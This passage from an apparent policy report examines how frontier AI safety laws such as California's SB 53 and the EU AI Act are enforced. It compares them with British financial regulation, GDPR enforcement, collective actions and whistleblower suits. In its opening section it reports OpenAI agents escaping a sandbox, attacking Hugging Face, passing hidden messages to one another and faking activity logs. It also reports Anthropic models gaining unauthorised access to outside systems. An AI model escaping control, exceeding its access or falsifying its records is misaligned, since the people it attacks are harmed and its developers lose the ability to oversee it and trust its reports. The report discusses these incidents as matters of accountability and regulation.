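| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The law's list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but only on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
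| Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents left one another hidden messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the usual explanation that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation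 OpenAI was running.

That explanation is right about three of the four categories. The exclusion for evaluations belongs to the fourth, on deception, and applies only to a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The fourth category also requires that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to judge. One could argue that an AI system that escapes, hides its tracks and attacks a company on its own obviously shows such a risk, or that an attack with no injuries and limited damage does not.

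The evidence of deception may also have come too late to affect the state's view. METR's report describing the faked logs came out in late August, after Snow had spoken. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the same hearing, listed only deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion as reportable, omitting the deception category.

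The New York and Illinois laws would probably give the same result once they apply in 2027, because their definitions are nearly the same. The EU's Code of Practice arguably covers the attack, since it requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt.

SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. The bill would have required a way to shut models down and yearly audits by outsiders. Its definition of a reportable incident also included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even when no one was injured. Wiener was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in making the claim, but the bill's text supports it fairly well. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack,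 since OpenAI didn't notice what its agents were doing. Governor Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. That page does not cite SB 53's own penalty clause, but the state could still use a breach of SB 53 as part of its unfair competition claim.

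The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company had assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The last allegation is a familiar deception claim. The nuisance claim is more ambitious because it treats dangerous testing as a harm to the public, whatever the company said about it.

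California had other leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, reports that Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 on condition of binding security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Other states had also turned to general law. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation in August into whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer-protection laws. Earlier that month, Alabama and 14 other states had written to OpenAI to demand that it stop the kind of testing that led to the attack.

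As in the Budapest Bank case, officials relied on general duties instead of the more specific law. A frontier developer's risk of legal action is therefore larger than SB 53's enforcement record suggests. But these cases began after an attack on another company became public, and general laws on deception and nuisance give officials little reason to look for problems before that point.

### The EU AI Office's first months

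The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission says the office spent the previous year receiving information and holding technical discussions with developers about how they assess and limit risk.

Forkast, a news site, counted no fines in the 32 days after the powers began. It reports that in August the office sent formal requests for information about safety and security, and about copyright and transparency, to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forkast guessed that a wave of enforcement would come in the last quarter of the year. A fine by December would have been remarkably fast, since the Dutch authority took about six years to handle the complaint from Uber's drivers.

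Staffing is a more useful sign of what to expect. Forkast puts the AI Office's staff at about 165 after its latest expansion, but they also work on other parts of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. However, the office has only a few dozen companies to watch, so its caseload is much smaller than a data protection authority's. It therefore needs fewer staff, and its difficulty is more likely to be hiring people who can judge a frontier developer's tests, because they are rarer.

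The office can also receive complaints through separate channels for the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on these models. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms, but the delay doesn't affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

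### Could the laws work without penalties?

SB 53's supporters can argue that the law should be judged by the information it produces rather than by fines. California's legislature said it wanted incident reporting so that the government could monitor new dangers and respond to them (AGORA reproduces the text). Ziosi and colleagues defend the law on the same ground in their Carnegie report. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment. From 2027 the emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports, so the public will learn something about incidents even if no company is fined.

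Publicity and investors may also discipline developers more than a $1 million penalty could. After the attack became public, OpenAI, which was preparing for an initial public offering, said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. It also paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

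OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, thought the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford such monitoring, but that it might also be necessary.

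All this is evidence that publicity changes what developers do. But the publicity began because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it. If the agents had attacked a less alert company, OpenAI might have had nothing to respond to. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure also left out the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters later linked to its agents.

The evidence-gathering argument has a similar weakness. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they count how incident reports are sorted among the choices that will shape the law for years. In the summer of 2026, the law did not require a report on the most important incident of the year. California learned of it from the companies involved, and the legislature then had to hold a hearing to find out whether anyone should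 have told the state.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted part of this a month or two before the law took effect. It argued that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying at all. That could be too pessimistic, because the published frameworks do exist, but most of the law's other duties produce documents that outsiders can't see. Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law.

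Developers can also lower the standard they have to meet. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, KQED reports. A company that openly drops such a promise from its framework can no longer be held to it.

California is considering a stronger law. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety proposals, which were announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations, and a new Californian law normally takes effect the following January unless two thirds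 of legislators vote to speed it up (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom has signed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

### The duties most and least at risk

The duties to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model, are the least likely to suffer an enforcement gap. Missing documents are easy to spot, campaigners and journalists are looking for them, and imposing a penalty requires no expert evidence. The duties may never lead to a fine, because a company with billions in revenue has little reason to break them. About 90% confidence that they will avoid an enforcement gap seems fair, though partly because they require so little.

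The duty most likely to go unenforced is reporting dangerous behaviour that happens inside the company and hurts nobody outside it, especially when a model deceives its own developer. If a developer wrongly decided that such an incident didn't count, the mistake would normally stay secret, and the company would suffer little if it came out. The Hugging Face attack was unusually visible, and even then the state saw nothing to enforce. Confidence in this judgement should be lower, about 75%, because employees might report what they see, and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could find incidents that developers kept to themselves.

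The duty to follow one's own framework lies between the two, and its enforcement depends heavily on how precisely the company wrote the framework. The EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is the vaguest, but it is probably less likely to go unenforced than California's reporting duty (perhaps 65% confidence), because the AI Office can test the models itself and its fines grow with the company's revenue. The office's first formal decision against a developer would be the best evidence of whether this is right.

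## Do regulators do better than individual claimants?

Regulators have won compensation for far more people than individual lawsuits have, but they have often taken years to act, and nobody could force them to start. The fullest record comes from British financial regulation, which has relied on broad principles for more than two decades.

### Duties without a right to damages

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British banks, lenders and insurers treat their customers. In 2013 it took over that job from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), along with a list of general duties called the Principles. Principle 6 requires a firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly.

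Customers who lose money because a firm broke one of the regulator's rules can normally sue for damages. But *Part 9A Rules and Guidance*, in the main statute on financial services, lets the regulator remove that right for particular rules, and the regulator has done so for the Principles. According to Ouseley (2011), the High Court judgment in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, the FSA had worded the Principles very generally and feared that private lawsuits would settle what they meant, when it wanted to control their interpretation itself.

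Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, but customers cannot sue over it. BCLP's *What will the disputes landscape look like for firms* (2022) explains that this is because the FCA placed the duty among its Principles. Another law firm, Stewarts, objects in *FCA new Consumer Duty to improve consumer protection in retail financial markets* that this leaves people with large losses undercompensated and may weaken deterrence.

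Supervisors can investigate a firm, fine it, censure it publicly or ask a court to make it repay customers, without any customer having to sue. Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Under section 404 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA can order a whole industry to compensate people.

| | Court claim | Ombudsman | Section 404 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
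| **Who starts it** | The customer | The customer, after complaining to the firm | The FCA |
| **Cost to the customer** | Legal fees, and often the other side's if the claim fails | None | None |
| **Test** | Whether the firm broke the law | What is "fair and reasonable" | Whether the firm broke the scheme's criteria |
| **Is breach of a Principle enough?** | No | It can be | No, because a court must be able to remedy the loss |
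| **Who searches the records** | The customer, through the court | The ombudsman, by asking the firm | The firm |

The ombudsman can compensate people for distress and accept evidence that a court would exclude. If the customer accepts the decision, the firm must comply. The banks' barrister told the High Court in 2011 that the vast majority of complaints about payment protection insurance were for sums of up to £1,000 or £2,000. People with claims that small would usually lose money by suing, but complaining is free.

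### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Banks sold it widely, often to people who could not have claimed on it or did not know it was optional. The FSA pointed out that no detailed rule specifically banned selling a policy to someone who could never claim under it. The Principles covered such a sale, though in some cases the sale might also have broken a detailed rule.

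In July 2008 the ombudsman's chairman told the FSA in a letter that complainants were only a "tiny fraction" of the people owed money, since less confident customers might never complain. The chairman argued that leaving individuals to bring complaints was the wrong way to deal with a systemic problem. The FSA did not publish its response until August 2010, when it told firms how to judge PPI complaints and listed common failings in past sales.

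The banks argued in court that a Principle nobody can sue over cannot create a duty to pay compensation, and that a firm that had followed the detailed sales rules had done all the law required. Ouseley rejected both arguments on 20 April 2011. He held that removing the right to sue affected only lawsuits, and that the ombudsman would break its own legal duty if it ignored the Principles. The detailed rules apply the Principles to particular situations but do not cover everything the Principles require, so a bank could follow every detailed rule and still owe compensation.

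The banks accepted the judgment, and payments rose almost nineteenfold, from £28.6 million in April 2011 to £535.5 million in December, according to the FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*. By the end of 2019 the total had reached £38.3 billion. In 2011 Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* had estimated the cost of the FSA's measures at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. The total includes claims that banks would have paid anyway, but the estimate was still far too low.

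Customers made more than 32.4 million complaints to firms about payment protection insurance (PPI) (Jones, 2020, *FCA publishes final PPI complaints report*). *Loan insurance complaints in Britain jumped in late 2019* reports that only about two million went on to the ombudsman. The ombudsman upheld 89% of PPI complaints in the year to March 2009 and 17% in the last three months of 2019, by which time banks were applying its approach themselves. A fairly small number of decisions thus changed how firms handled millions of other cases.

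It is harder to judge how much the Principles themselves contributed. The ombudsman's barrister argued that they made little difference because detailed rules repeated the important ones. He knew of no PPI complaint that had succeeded on a Principle when the firm had obeyed every rule. Ouseley could not confirm this, since the sample decisions didn't say clearly which duty the firm had broken. Free complaints and a known method for deciding them probably mattered more than the Principles' wording.

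PPI redress also depended on customers coming forward, which the ombudsman's chairman had warned against. The FCA set a deadline of 29 August 2019 and advertised it for two years. It reported that firms received 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign and 8.9 million in the last fourteen. Many people with valid claims had evidently needed a reminder, years after the money became available.

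### Motor finance

For car loans, the FCA tried to make firms do the searching. Lenders had paid commission to the dealers who arranged loans, and some let dealers raise the customer's interest rate to earn more commission. Many borrowers never learned of this. An FCA scheme covers loans from April 2007 to November 2024.

A section 404 scheme cannot rest on the Principles alone, so the FCA based its motor finance scheme on a duty that courts enforce, the ban on "unfair relationships" between lenders and borrowers in the Consumer Credit Act 1974, according to Mayer Brown's *FCA finalises Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme* (2026). That duty is about as vague as Principle 6, but borrowers can sue over it. Macfarlanes' *Motor finance redress* traces the scheme to three borrowers' lawsuits that reached the Supreme Court together. In August 2025 the Court rejected most of their arguments but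 found that one of the borrowers, Marcus Johnson, had been in an unfair relationship with the lender. The FCA published its proposals two months later. The FCA's largest current redress effort therefore depends on a private claim, and it might have had no legal basis if nobody had been able to sue.

Under the final scheme, published on 30 March 2026, lenders must go through their files and contact people who are probably owed money, including those who never complained. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) says 12.1 million agreements qualify, for an average of about £830 each. The FCA expects 75% of eligible customers to claim, for a total of £7.5 billion. Customers can still opt out and sue.

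The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme analyst briefing* (2026) estimates that firms would spend about £1.65 billion running the scheme, compared with £7.96 billion handling complaints and court cases without it. The FCA made these forecasts in support of its own scheme, but a saving is plausible because one set of criteria would replace millions of separate arguments.

No one has received money under the motor finance scheme yet. Three lenders and a group called Consumer Voice challenged it, and on 2 July the Upper Tribunal, which hears such challenges, suspended the duty to calculate and pay compensation. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put some loans in the wrong category when calculating customers' losses, and asked Barclays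 to pause its settlement offers. Wraight's *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (2026) reports that the average effect should be under £10 per agreement.

If the Tribunal strikes the scheme down, the FCA may tell lenders to answer complaints one at a time. Consulting on a revised scheme could delay payments until 2028 or beyond, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*. By then, borrowers with the oldest loans would have waited more than twenty years.

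### Principles-based supervision before the 2008 crisis

Regulators can also fail to use their powers at all. Before the crisis, the FSA promoted "principles-based regulation", which meant cutting detailed rules, describing the outcomes it wanted and letting firms' senior managers decide how to achieve them. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a bank the FSA supervised. The FSA's internal review, published in March 2008, found that it had assigned too few people to the bank, that its managers had not overseen them properly, and that its supervisors had engaged too little with the bank.

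In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, had already argued that the approach works only while firms and the regulator trust each other to interpret the principles sensibly. Firms take a principle seriously only if they expect the regulator to enforce it, but if the regulator enforces it harshly, they demand detailed guidance to protect themselves, and the principle turns back into rules. In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), Black described how the financial crisis discredited the approach while the Principles stayed in the rulebook.

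The Turner Review, the FSA's own March 2009 account of the financial crisis, found that supervisors had checked whether banks had the right systems and procedures but had seldom challenged their business models. The same month, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

That remark puts too much of the blame on principles. Detailed international rules on how much capital banks had to hold failed too. The crisis is better evidence against leaving firms to judge their own compliance. Frontier AI laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks have the same weakness, and the authorities enforcing them have far fewer staff than the FSA had.

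### What the cross-country studies found

In *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer compared private and public enforcement in 49 countries. They asked lawyers about the rules for selling shares to the public, then scored each country on what companies had to disclose, how easily investors could recover losses, and what powers the regulator had. They compared these scores with measures such as the size of the stock market and the number of listed companies. Countries with stronger disclosure and liability rules had more developed markets, while the regulator's powers made little difference.

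Jackson and Roe replied in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009) that a list of legal powers doesn't show whether a regulator uses them. They measured the regulator's budget relative to the economy and its staff relative to the population. On those measures, public enforcement mattered about as much as disclosure rules and more than private liability.

Both studies find correlations, and some of the relationship Jackson and Roe found may exist because countries with large stock markets can afford large regulators. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) came closer to a causal test by following EU countries as they adopted the same securities directives at different times. Shares became cheaper and easier to trade after adoption, especially where governments implemented the directives strictly.

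Investors can also detect their losses more easily than job applicants rejected by software, because they know they own shares and can see the price fall. These studies may therefore overstate how well private enforcement would work for applicants. Their most useful lesson for AI law is Jackson and Roe's point that formal legal powers are a poor measure of enforcement. Texas, for example, had the power to enforce its biometric law for two decades before it sued anyone.

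### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey the law if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would gain by breaking it. The economist Gary Becker set out the general theory in 1968. Suppose a bank can make £10 million from unfair sales and has a 20% chance of getting caught. Only a penalty above £50 million would deter the bank. If it only had to repay the £10 million, its expected cost would be £2 million, and it would come out £8 million ahead on average.

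Compensation helps customers, but it deters poorly on its own. The FCA expects a quarter of eligible customers not to claim under the motor finance scheme, so a lender would keep some of what it owed even after the regulator had caught it. However, the lender must pay to run the scheme, which offsets part of what it keeps.

The chance of being fined can be very small. According to noyb, 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine. If that were the chance of a fine for each breach, the fine would have to be about 77 times the gain to make breaches unprofitable on average. The real chance is lower because most breaches never become a case, but a company that repeats a breach for years gives investigators many opportunities to catch it. The €825 million fine on Uber may deter other companies mainly by making them think a fine is more likely.

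Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability deters poorly when the harm exceeds everything a company owns, because no penalty can be large enough, and when victims are unlikely to sue. Both conditions strengthen the case for checking a company's precautions in advance. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could easily meet the first condition, and most of the small harms from automated decisions meet the second.

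### What regulators depend on

The FCA charges fees to the firms it regulates and employs roughly 5,000 people, compared with about 165 at the EU's AI Office. Even so, it admitted in November 2026 that it had made a mistake with car loans, and its predecessor, also large, neglected Northern Rock. Staff numbers matter less than whether the regulator puts enough capable people on the right firm. A supervisor judging a frontier developer's tests needs to know roughly as much as the people who ran them, and developers pay those people very well.

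Regulators can also get documents that claimants can't. The parts of the motor finance scheme still in force require lenders to identify affected loans and gather data on commissions, and dealers have a month to hand over documents that lenders request. A similar duty would suit cases involving a biased hiring or credit model, because the company has a list of everyone the model scored and rejected applicants don't.

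A regulator also needs freedom to bring unpopular cases. Adair Turner, who chaired the FSA, told members of Parliament in 2009 that political pressure before the financial crisis had been for lighter regulation. In January 2025 the Treasury asked to intervene in the motor finance appeals because it feared the effect on lenders, and the Supreme Court refused. American regulators are more exposed to political pressure. The FTC, for example, cancelled its order against Rytr after a change of administration.

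British ministers are now changing the system by legislation. They say the reforms will make it more predictable and that the ombudsman sometimes acts as a "quasi-regulator", according to New Law Journal's *Financial Ombudsman to return to its roots*. Under a bill that was before Parliament in August, a firm that had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules would satisfy the "fair and reasonable" test. The bill would also set a ten-year limit on complaints, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026), but many car loans in the current scheme are older than that. The Principles are FCA rules, so the bill's effect on vague duties will depend on whether the Principles count as "relevant".

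Regulators can also decline to act. The FSA excluded more sophisticated business customers from a compensation scheme for interest-rate products, and an independent review later criticised how it had done so. The FCA refused in December 2021 to seek more compensation, and a parliamentary group challenged that refusal in the High Court in *APPG v FCA*. In such challenges, judges consider whether the decision was lawful, not whether they would have made the same one.

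The EU Court of Justice confirmed a similar limit for the GDPR in September 2024, in case C-768/21. An employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that they had not passed the data on, and reported the breach to Hesse's data protection authority. The bank did not tell the customer, who found out and complained to the authority. The authority took no action against the bank, so the customer asked a court to order the authority to intervene and fine the bank.

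The Court held that an authority that finds a breach need not fine the company, or use any other corrective power, if doing so isn't necessary to fix the breach and ensure compliance. In exceptional cases, it may take no corrective action when the company has already ended the breach and made sure it won't recur. A complainant has no right to have the company fined. The authority must still investigate with due care, and the same court had held in December 2023 that national judges must review an authority's decision on a complaint in full.

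The result seems right in the savings bank's case, since a fine would have added little. But it also means that complainants cannot insist on a company being punished, and an authority short of staff can lawfully close awkward cases. Complainants still have a right to a reasoned answer, which they can challenge in court.

British consumer groups approved by the Treasury have a stronger version of that right. They can send the FCA a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that seems to harm consumers significantly, and the FCA must publish a response within 90 days. It can decide to do nothing, but it must explain why. California's frontier AI law offers nothing similar to complainants such as the Midas Project.

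## Do collective actions and whistleblower suits do better?

Organisations do better than individuals, and sometimes act faster than regulators, but few of their powers apply to a safety breach that has not yet hurt anyone. The most promising power is the European injunction, a court order to stop an unlawful practice, because an organisation can get one without proving that anybody lost money. American law also pays insiders who expose fraud and lets residents sue polluters, but no frontier AI law does either.

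### Organisations under the GDPR

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf, as Uber's drivers did through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. National law may also let such a body act without anyone's request, though not to claim compensation.

Complaints by organisations have led to very large fines, including Meta's €1.2 billion, but slowly. noyb complained about the advertising company Xandr in 2020, and Norway's authority fined it €8.5 million in October 2026. A 2019 complaint against Spotify led to a fine of about €5 million in 2023, after noyb went to court over the Swedish authority's inaction. These cases come from noyb's list of successes, so they don't show how many complaints failed.

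An organisation that sues the company directly doesn't need the authority. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, sued Meta over Facebook's App Center, which offered free games and treated a click on the play button as consent to pass on the player's data. No user had asked vzbv to sue. In April 2022 (C-319/20) the EU Court of Justice held that an organisation can sue without identifying an affected person, as long as the processing is liable to affect identifiable people's rights. In July 2024 (C-757/22) it held that an organisation can also sue over a failure to inform people properly. The German courts gave their first judgment in 2014 and their last in March 2025, so it took over a decade to get the clear rule that later claimants can use.

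### Consumer bodies and the AI Act

The EU's Representative Actions Directive has applied since June 2023. It requires every member state to let approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation for consumers when a company breaks an EU law listed in its annex. Article 110 of the AI Act adds that Act to the list from August 2026.

To get an injunction, the organisation has to show a breach that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. It doesn't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless. A court might therefore order a company to run a safety test it skipped, even if skipping it injured nobody and a claim for damages would fail.

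Nobody seems to have used a collective action to enforce the AI Act against a frontier developer. The developer's best defence would be Article 88, which gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties on general-purpose models. On that reading, a national court could not decide whether a developer has mitigated systemic risk. A consumer body could answer that Article 88 only divides work between public authorities, and that Article 110 opened the whole Act to collective actions without excluding those duties. Both readings are plausible, and the Court of Justice would probably have to choose between them.

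A developer might also object that the directive protects consumers, whereas an attack on a power grid threatens everyone. This objection looks weaker because consumers are among those threatened.

The organisation would still have to prove the breach. The directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, but only after the organisation has produced enough of its own to support the case. The obvious evidence to start with would be the developer's published safety framework and model reports.

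### The order against Grok

A Dutch case shows how quickly a court can grant an injunction. In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit images with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

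The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*. It applied for an urgent order on 19 February, and the Amsterdam District Court (2026) granted one on 26 March.

Because Offlimits sought no damages, the court did not require it to name its supporters or show how many people it spoke for. The claims rested on the GDPR for images of real people and on ordinary Dutch tort law for child abuse images, since some of those depict nobody real. xAI and X said they had already added effective safeguards, but that no safeguard could be guaranteed to work every time. Offlimits had used Grok on 9 March to make a video of a real person undressing, and the court held that the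 companies had not shown their measures worked.

The order carries a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It protects people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies in practice everywhere, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

The order is preliminary, and it came after millions of images had been generated. Offlimits could also prove its case with an ordinary account because the fault was in a public product. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased model, so the same procedure would have been of little use against OpenAI's tests in July 2026 until Hugging Face announced the attack.

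### Mass claims in the Netherlands

There is no reliable EU-wide total of actions under the directive because governments do not have to start reporting their numbers to the Commission until June 2027. The Netherlands keeps a public register of collective actions. Its collective actions law, the WAMCA, took effect in January 2020 and let organisations claim damages as well as injunctions. According to The Legal 500, the Dutch government implemented the directive by amending the WAMCA.

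*Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), an official evaluation, counted 95 actions up to the end of April 2025, or about 18 a year. Of these, 71 were full proceedings and the rest were urgent ones like the Grok case. Only 26 of the full proceedings had finished. No court had awarded collective damages, and the evaluation identified only two settlements.

Public-interest cases that seek no damages face lighter requirements before a court will hear them, and 55% of them had finished, compared with 21% of ordinary actions. An ordinary claimant must satisfy the court about its governance, funding and support, and wait at least three months in case other organisations want to bring the same claim. Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) reports that the first damages action to reach judgment, against the energy company Vattenfall, took about two and a half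 years in the lowest court alone.

The entry tests were meant to keep out claims brought mainly for profit, but they also hinder other claims. The unions FNV and CNV told the government in *Evaluatie WAMCA en positie vakbonden* (September 2026) that the law stops them from acting quickly against employers who break labour law, often at the expense of low-paid workers. The Italian unions that beat Deliveroo could sue in their own names.

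Commercial funders pay for many of the damages cases. The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that a funder covers the legal costs in return for a share of any award, and loses its money if the claim fails. Delay affects which cases get funded, because a funder that waits longer needs a larger award. In a hypothetical case, a funder spends €3 million on a claim with a 30% chance of success and would receive 20% of the award. It breaks even on average if the award is €50 million. If it has to wait five years and wants a return of 15% a year, the award has to be about €100 million. What counts as an acceptable return is still undecided.

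An injunction pays the funder nothing, so a safety case would have to rely on donations, grants or members' fees.

### American class actions

In an American class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all of them unless they opt out. The lawyers usually advance the costs and take their fee from the recovery, so people can pursue claims that would cost more than they are worth to bring alone.

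A judge must first certify the class. For a damages claim in federal court, the questions the members share must outweigh the ones that differ between them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Local managers made the decisions, so no single answer would explain why each woman was paid less or not promoted. Workday similarly argues that every employer chooses its own settings.

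Arbitration clauses stop many class actions before that point, and most of those that survive settle. Goldberg and Hansen's *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* cites a study of the Illinois biometric suits that found an average payment of $506 per person and $11.5 million for the lawyers. The gap looks larger than it is because the first figure is for one person and the second is for representing a whole class. In a hypothetical class of 50,000, payments of $506 would total $25.3 million.

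After *TransUnion*, if a safety breach has hurt nobody, only people facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk could sue in federal court, and only for an injunction. One person would probably struggle to show that a skipped test put them in particular in imminent danger.

### Rewards for insiders

The False Claims Act, a federal law from 1863, lets private people sue on the government's behalf when companies defraud it. The whistleblower files the case in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take it over. The whistleblower normally gets 15–25% of any money recovered if the department takes over and 25–30% if it doesn't. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that whistleblowers don't need to have been harmed themselves, because the act in effect assigns them part of the government's claim.

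The Justice Department reported recoveries of more than $2.9 billion under the act in fiscal year 2024 and more than $6.8 billion in 2025, when whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits. Most of the money comes from health care. (A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional, and that ruling went to appeal.)

The act would reach a frontier developer only if a false statement helped it get federal money. That could happen, since the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. If a developer's contract promised a sabotage test on every model it delivered, and the developer billed the government without running the test, an engineer who knew could sue before the model had harmed anyone. The promise would need to have mattered to the government's decision to pay.

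Most outside claimants fail because they cannot get the evidence, which insiders have already seen. But insiders risk their careers by coming forward, so a reward has to be large enough to justify that risk. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, probably less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. A California reward scheme would therefore need much larger penalties to work.

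### Citizen suits

Several American environmental laws let people sue polluters directly. Under the Clean Water Act, a claimant must give the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the polluter diligently in court. Penalties go to the US Treasury, though the court can make the polluter pay a winning claimant's legal costs.

Claimants in federal court still need a personal stake, but the threshold can be low. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a waste treatment plant had exceeded its permit's mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge found no proof of harm to the river, but the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because local residents had reasonably stopped swimming and fishing there.

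Two features of that case would be hard to reproduce for AI. The permit set a numerical limit and the law made the plant report its own discharges, so comparing the two documents revealed a breach. The residents also lived near the river, while a model with a skipped safety test doesn't threaten any particular person. A state could let its own courts hear claims from people who aren't specifically threatened, but under California's SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties.

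### SB 53's protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects insiders from punishment but doesn't pay them for reporting. The text, which AGORA reproduces, defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but the list doesn't include journalists. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the act has been breached, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

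If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees, and an injunction stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter.

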